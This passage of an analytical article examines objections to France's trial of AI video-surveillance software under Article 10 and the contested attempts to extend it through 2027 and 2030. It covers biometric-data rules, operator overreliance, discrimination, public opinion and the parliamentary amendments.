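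The prefecture illustrates the everyday use it had in mind with a case from the Olympics, when fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes were damaged on three successive nights. Officers considered setting the software to detect anyone approaching, but the case did not strictly fit the law, and preparing the order and posters would have taken too long. Staff reviewed the camera footage themselves and found that a stone marten had caused the damage.

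## Objections to the trial and the dispute over extending it

On civil liberties, the Comité d'évaluation found no breach of the Constitution, EU law or the French rules, but it called for very close supervision of any further use. This finding only partly addresses the objections that campaigners, opposition deputies and the Defender of Rights had raised. Those objections became more important once the government tried to keep the software in use.

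### Whether the software uses biometric data

EU law defines biometric data as personal data about someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allow or confirm their unique identification. The Constitutional Council used the same definition in 2023. If data from analysing a person's silhouette or gait met this definition, the software would break Article 10's ban on processing biometric data.

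In a dossier for members of Parliament, La Quadrature du Net (2023) went through the definition of biometric data part by part and called for a ban on the technology. The last part of the definition, unique identification, is the difficult one. The software clearly analyses bodies and how they move, but whether it identifies anyone depends on whether identification means only picking a person out of a crowd or also being able to recognise that person again.

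The Comité d'évaluation replied that the detection algorithms used no biometric data or other identifying details, such as the colour of someone's clothes. Detecting the eight events did not require the software to analyse gait, emotions or body temperature. The committee was less sure about operators looking for the same person on other cameras after an alert and following them by eye. It acknowledged that the lawfulness of this practice is disputed and accepted it "at this stage".

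The committee seems to be right about the eight events, because software that cannot tell a bag's owner from a stranger standing beside it does not identify anyone. The objection would be much stronger against software that matched people by appearance. The committee asked whether a future law should allow such matching, for example to trace the owner of an abandoned bag. It also noted that the CNCDH, France's national human-rights commission, had gone further in June 2024, accepting that the ban on biometric identification might have an exception for serious and imminent threats to life, safety or vital sites.

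The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including some that help police assess the risk that a person will commit an offence or become a victim. The committee accepted that the software might fall into this group, but thought an exemption applied because the software only improves the result of a human activity already carried out. This is a strange description, since the software analyses the footage first and a person checks afterwards. The high-risk label may make little practical difference, because the committee also found that Article 10 already contains most of the duties it would bring, such as human oversight, technical documentation and logging.

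### Whether operators defer to the alerts

Article 10 relies on a person to judge each alert. The Defender of Rights told the committee that people tend to trust automated systems too much. She questioned how much freedom officers really have once an alert reaches them, and whether their training covered this bias.

The trial's figures suggest that operators did not defer to the software. RATP's staff passed on almost none of the Olympic alerts. Officers at the Cannes film festival were overwhelmed with alarms and never sent anyone out in response. If anything, the risk in Cannes was that officers would stop paying attention.

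The software made obvious mistakes, such as reporting benches as luggage, and operators quickly learn to distrust such a system. They are more likely to defer to software that is usually right, because checking its alerts starts to feel unnecessary. They are also more likely to defer when an alert concerns something ambiguous, such as a person standing in a sensitive zone. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how officers would treat more accurate software. The Comité d'évaluation asked whether the law should require certified training on how to treat alerts, and whether two people should routinely decide together on doubtful alerts.

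### Discrimination and deterrence

Bias could enter through the software or through the people who set it up. The Defender of Rights suggested, for example, that a system might treat equipment used by disabled people as a forbidden object, or that police might use it to find groups of people standing around in working-class neighbourhoods. She recognised that the short list of permitted events limits these risks.

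The committee added that a user could target younger or poorer supporters by monitoring only one stand of a stadium. It also warned that the false alerts about seated people could be misused to target homeless people.

The users denied any bias, pointing out that intrusion detection flags everyone who enters a zone, including their own maintenance staff. SNCF let only managers change the settings, so an ordinary operator could not aim the software at a particular group. RATP chose stations near venues or at major interchanges, such as Châtelet and République. The committee found no discriminatory use.

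This is reasonable evidence that nobody chose the sites to target a group. It is much weaker evidence about the software, because the committee based its finding on the choice of sites and the users' own accounts rather than on a comparison of error rates between groups.

Critics also fear a "chilling effect", in which people avoid lawful activities because they feel watched. SNCF said the software had no effect on freedom of movement and made passengers feel safer. The Comité d'évaluation could not establish either a deterrent effect or a positive one. Its survey suggested that the great majority of people had not changed their movements, but few had noticed the posters, and people cannot avoid a camera system they do not know about.

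### The fear of a first step

In a 2019 paper on facial recognition, CNIL warned that trials must not be used to accustom people to intrusive surveillance in preparation for more of it. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human-rights association, objected in *Médaille d'or de la surveillance pour la France* (2024) that the government had rushed the law through Parliament under an accelerated procedure in 2023, although Paris had won the Games in 2017. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) calls the government's approach a "strategy of small steps" that prevents any real public debate.

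Early developments gave this view some support. In June 2023, before anyone had used the software under Article 10, the Senate adopted a bill on biometric recognition in public spaces. RATP and SNCF also raised the possibility of using algorithmic video analysis to run their services, for example to measure passenger flows or adjust train frequency.

The Comité d'évaluation answered that any move to more intrusive tools would be a future political choice, outside its remit. RATP had promised not to use the images to discipline staff. But the committee also set out questions for Parliament about extending the technology's use. One was whether to add fight detection, which would require analysing behaviour. Another was whether to allow any use connected with people's safety and let each operator choose the events. The committee warned that this would make the software an ordinary police technique,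 available even to intelligence services and border police.

The committee also wanted the authorities to stop local councils and private companies from using such software outside the trial. La Quadrature du Net had complained to CNIL about the police prefecture's use of it at the Olympics. On 5 December 2024, CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024) announced several formal notices to the state and to municipalities, but these concerned other software. BriefCam's software searches recorded footage, so the notices do not show that anyone broke the trial's rules. CNIL also restated the general rule that, outside Article 10, using augmented cameras in real time in public spaces is in principle forbidden unless the purpose is purely statistical.

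### What the public thought

The committee commissioned the polling company Verian to survey 1,005 people. Three discussion groups followed in Paris and Marseille in December 2024.

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Favour AI analysis that cannot recognise individuals | 81% |
| Favour AI that recognises individuals or their physical characteristics | 76% |
| Think AI will make general surveillance commonplace | 62% |
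| Think it may be misused | 59% |
| Think it could lead to discrimination | 54% |

Supporters of the software can cite large majorities in its favour. In the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du vendredi 10 juillet 2026* (2026), the deputy Christophe Marion argued for wider use of number-plate readers and cited the public's acceptance of algorithmic video analysis at the Olympics as a sign that people were ready.

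Opponents can point to respondents' fears and priorities. Asked how best to improve public safety, 38% of respondents chose more police on the streets and 18% chose cameras with AI. Although 61% had heard of the trial, only one in five said they knew precisely what it involved.

The small gap between 81% and 76% is perhaps the most useful result. Most respondents would have accepted the software even without the ban on recognising individuals, which was central to the legal case for the trial. Public support is therefore poor evidence that people endorsed the limits in Article 10. The small gap also suggests that a government wanting to go further might meet little public resistance, as critics fear.

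### The failed extension of 2025

Article 10 was due to expire on 31 March 2025, and the users wanted to continue. The Comité d'évaluation declined to recommend stopping the system, extending it or making it permanent. It said the trial covered too few products and too unusual an event to support a general judgment on AI in video surveillance. The Sénat also found the results too limited to justify making the system permanent or abandoning it, but it saw several reasons to extend the trial.

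The government used a bill on security in public transport to propose extending the trial. Its *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)* in the Assemblée nationale moved the trial's end date to 31 December 2027 and the deadline for the next evaluation to 30 September 2027. The deputy Pauget proposed the same dates in *Amendement n° 211 (Rect)*, and the Assembly adopted both amendments.

The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025 as a legislative rider, a provision not sufficiently linked to the bill containing it. Because this objection was procedural, the government could put the same extension into a more suitable bill.

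By then Article 10 had expired. La Quadrature du Net cites Paris Saint-Germain football matches among the events for which prefects had authorised the software, including one on the weekend of 15 and 16 March 2025, about two weeks before the article expired. From 1 April, no new operation could legally start under Article 10.

### Revival in the 2030 Games law

The government tried again to extend the trial in Article 35 of its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, with the same end date of 31 December 2027. The extension would end more than two years before those Games. The bill's rapporteur acknowledged this before the Assemblée nationale's law committee, but said that a trial should not go on forever. The rapporteur argued for continuing it because the 2024 timetable had been too short to find out what the technology could do.

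Deputies on both the left and the far right objected. The Socialists Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025), in *Amendement n° CL7*, tried to delete the extension. Tavel, Trouvé and Vannier, of La France insoumise, wanted to repeal Article 10 and argued that the government was preparing to make the software part of ordinary law. Guitton, Bordes and colleagues (2025), of the far-right Rassemblement national, proposed in *Amendement n° CL44* to allow the software only from 1 to 17 February 2030, the dates of the Winter Games. As a fallback, they proposed ending the trial a year earlier, on 31 December 2026. The law committee rejected the Socialist amendment and both of Guitton's.

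Deputies were still debating Article 35 on 17 December 2025, so the gap in legal cover lasted more than eight months. The gap had closed by June 2026, when K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026) gave the trial's current end date as 31 December 2027 in *Amendement n° CL513* and were already opposing the next extension.

### The RIPOST law of 2026

That extension was Article 19 of RIPOST, a broad public-order bill that also dealt with illegal raves and number-plate readers. The interior minister behind it, Laurent Nuñez, had been the Paris police prefect during the Games and had represented the users on the evaluation committee.

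In June 2026 the National Assembly's law committee deleted Article 19. Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement n° CL318*, argued that the evaluations showed the software was ineffective. This overstates what the evaluators wrote, though it fairly describes the software's performance on several event types. Another amendment in the Assembly cited the software's false alerts and quoted CNIL's warning that such tools could lead to the analysis of people everywhere.

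The government restored the article in July through the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026). It stressed that the purposes were still to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people. It wanted to test the software in more varied and more frequent situations, as a Senate inquiry had recommended, and gave an international summit and a tourist site as examples.

The final text, printed in the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mardi 21 juillet 2026* (2026), runs the trial to 31 December 2030. It drops the requirement that an event be sporting, recreational or cultural. It also adds buildings and places open to the public, together with their surroundings, if they are particularly exposed to the same risks, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places qualify. How long a prefect can authorise the software now depends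 on the location:

| Location or camera | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|
| Events, their surroundings and the transport serving them | One month, renewable |
| Places permanently at risk | As long as the permit for the site's cameras |
| Places at risk in exceptional circumstances | Three months, renewable |
| Drones | As long as the permit for the drone |

La Quadrature du Net warned that renewable three-month authorisations could make the surveillance almost permanent. The new text goes further for places permanently at risk, where the prefect need not reconsider the software every three months. The Constitutional Council's 2023 ruling had counted the one-month limit among the safeguards that made Article 10 acceptable. However, the new text requires the authorities to suspend an authorisation as soon as its conditions are no longer met, which largely writes the ruling's reservation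 into law.

The Council upheld most of the RIPOST law on 14 August 2026, as reported in RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). The extension remained in the published law as Article 50. Algorithmic video analysis therefore has a legal basis until the end of 2030, a period that includes the Winter Games. The new law adds no predetermined events and still leaves the list to a decree, so adding to the Decree's eight would require another decree.

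The government's argument for wider testing is partly convincing, since quieter sites would not have the heavy policing that made the Olympics a poor test. But more sites will not produce better evidence unless someone also measures what the software misses. The only change the RIPOST text makes to the evaluation is to move the deadline from September 2027 to September 2030. In September 2026, La Quadrature du Net reported that the minister's list of places was still unpublished, and asked which companies would supply the software and whether the evaluation committee would return.

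### The attempt to include shops

Paul Midy, a deputy from President Macron's party, wants to let shops use similar software to detect theft. This would be a larger change of purpose than anything in the RIPOST law, since Article 10 does not cover risks to property alone. In his January 2026 report to the Assemblée nationale, Midy said he had rewritten his bill to include Article 10's safeguards, and presented it as a chance to measure how much the technology helps shopkeepers. The Assemblée nationale adopted the bill at first reading, as a trial lasting until 31 December 2027.

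With the bill making slow progress, Midy tried to add its contents to the RIPOST law. The joint committee of deputies and senators that settled the final text removed his amendment. La Quadrature du Net reports that shops continue to install such software on a large scale despite CNIL's finding against Veesion.
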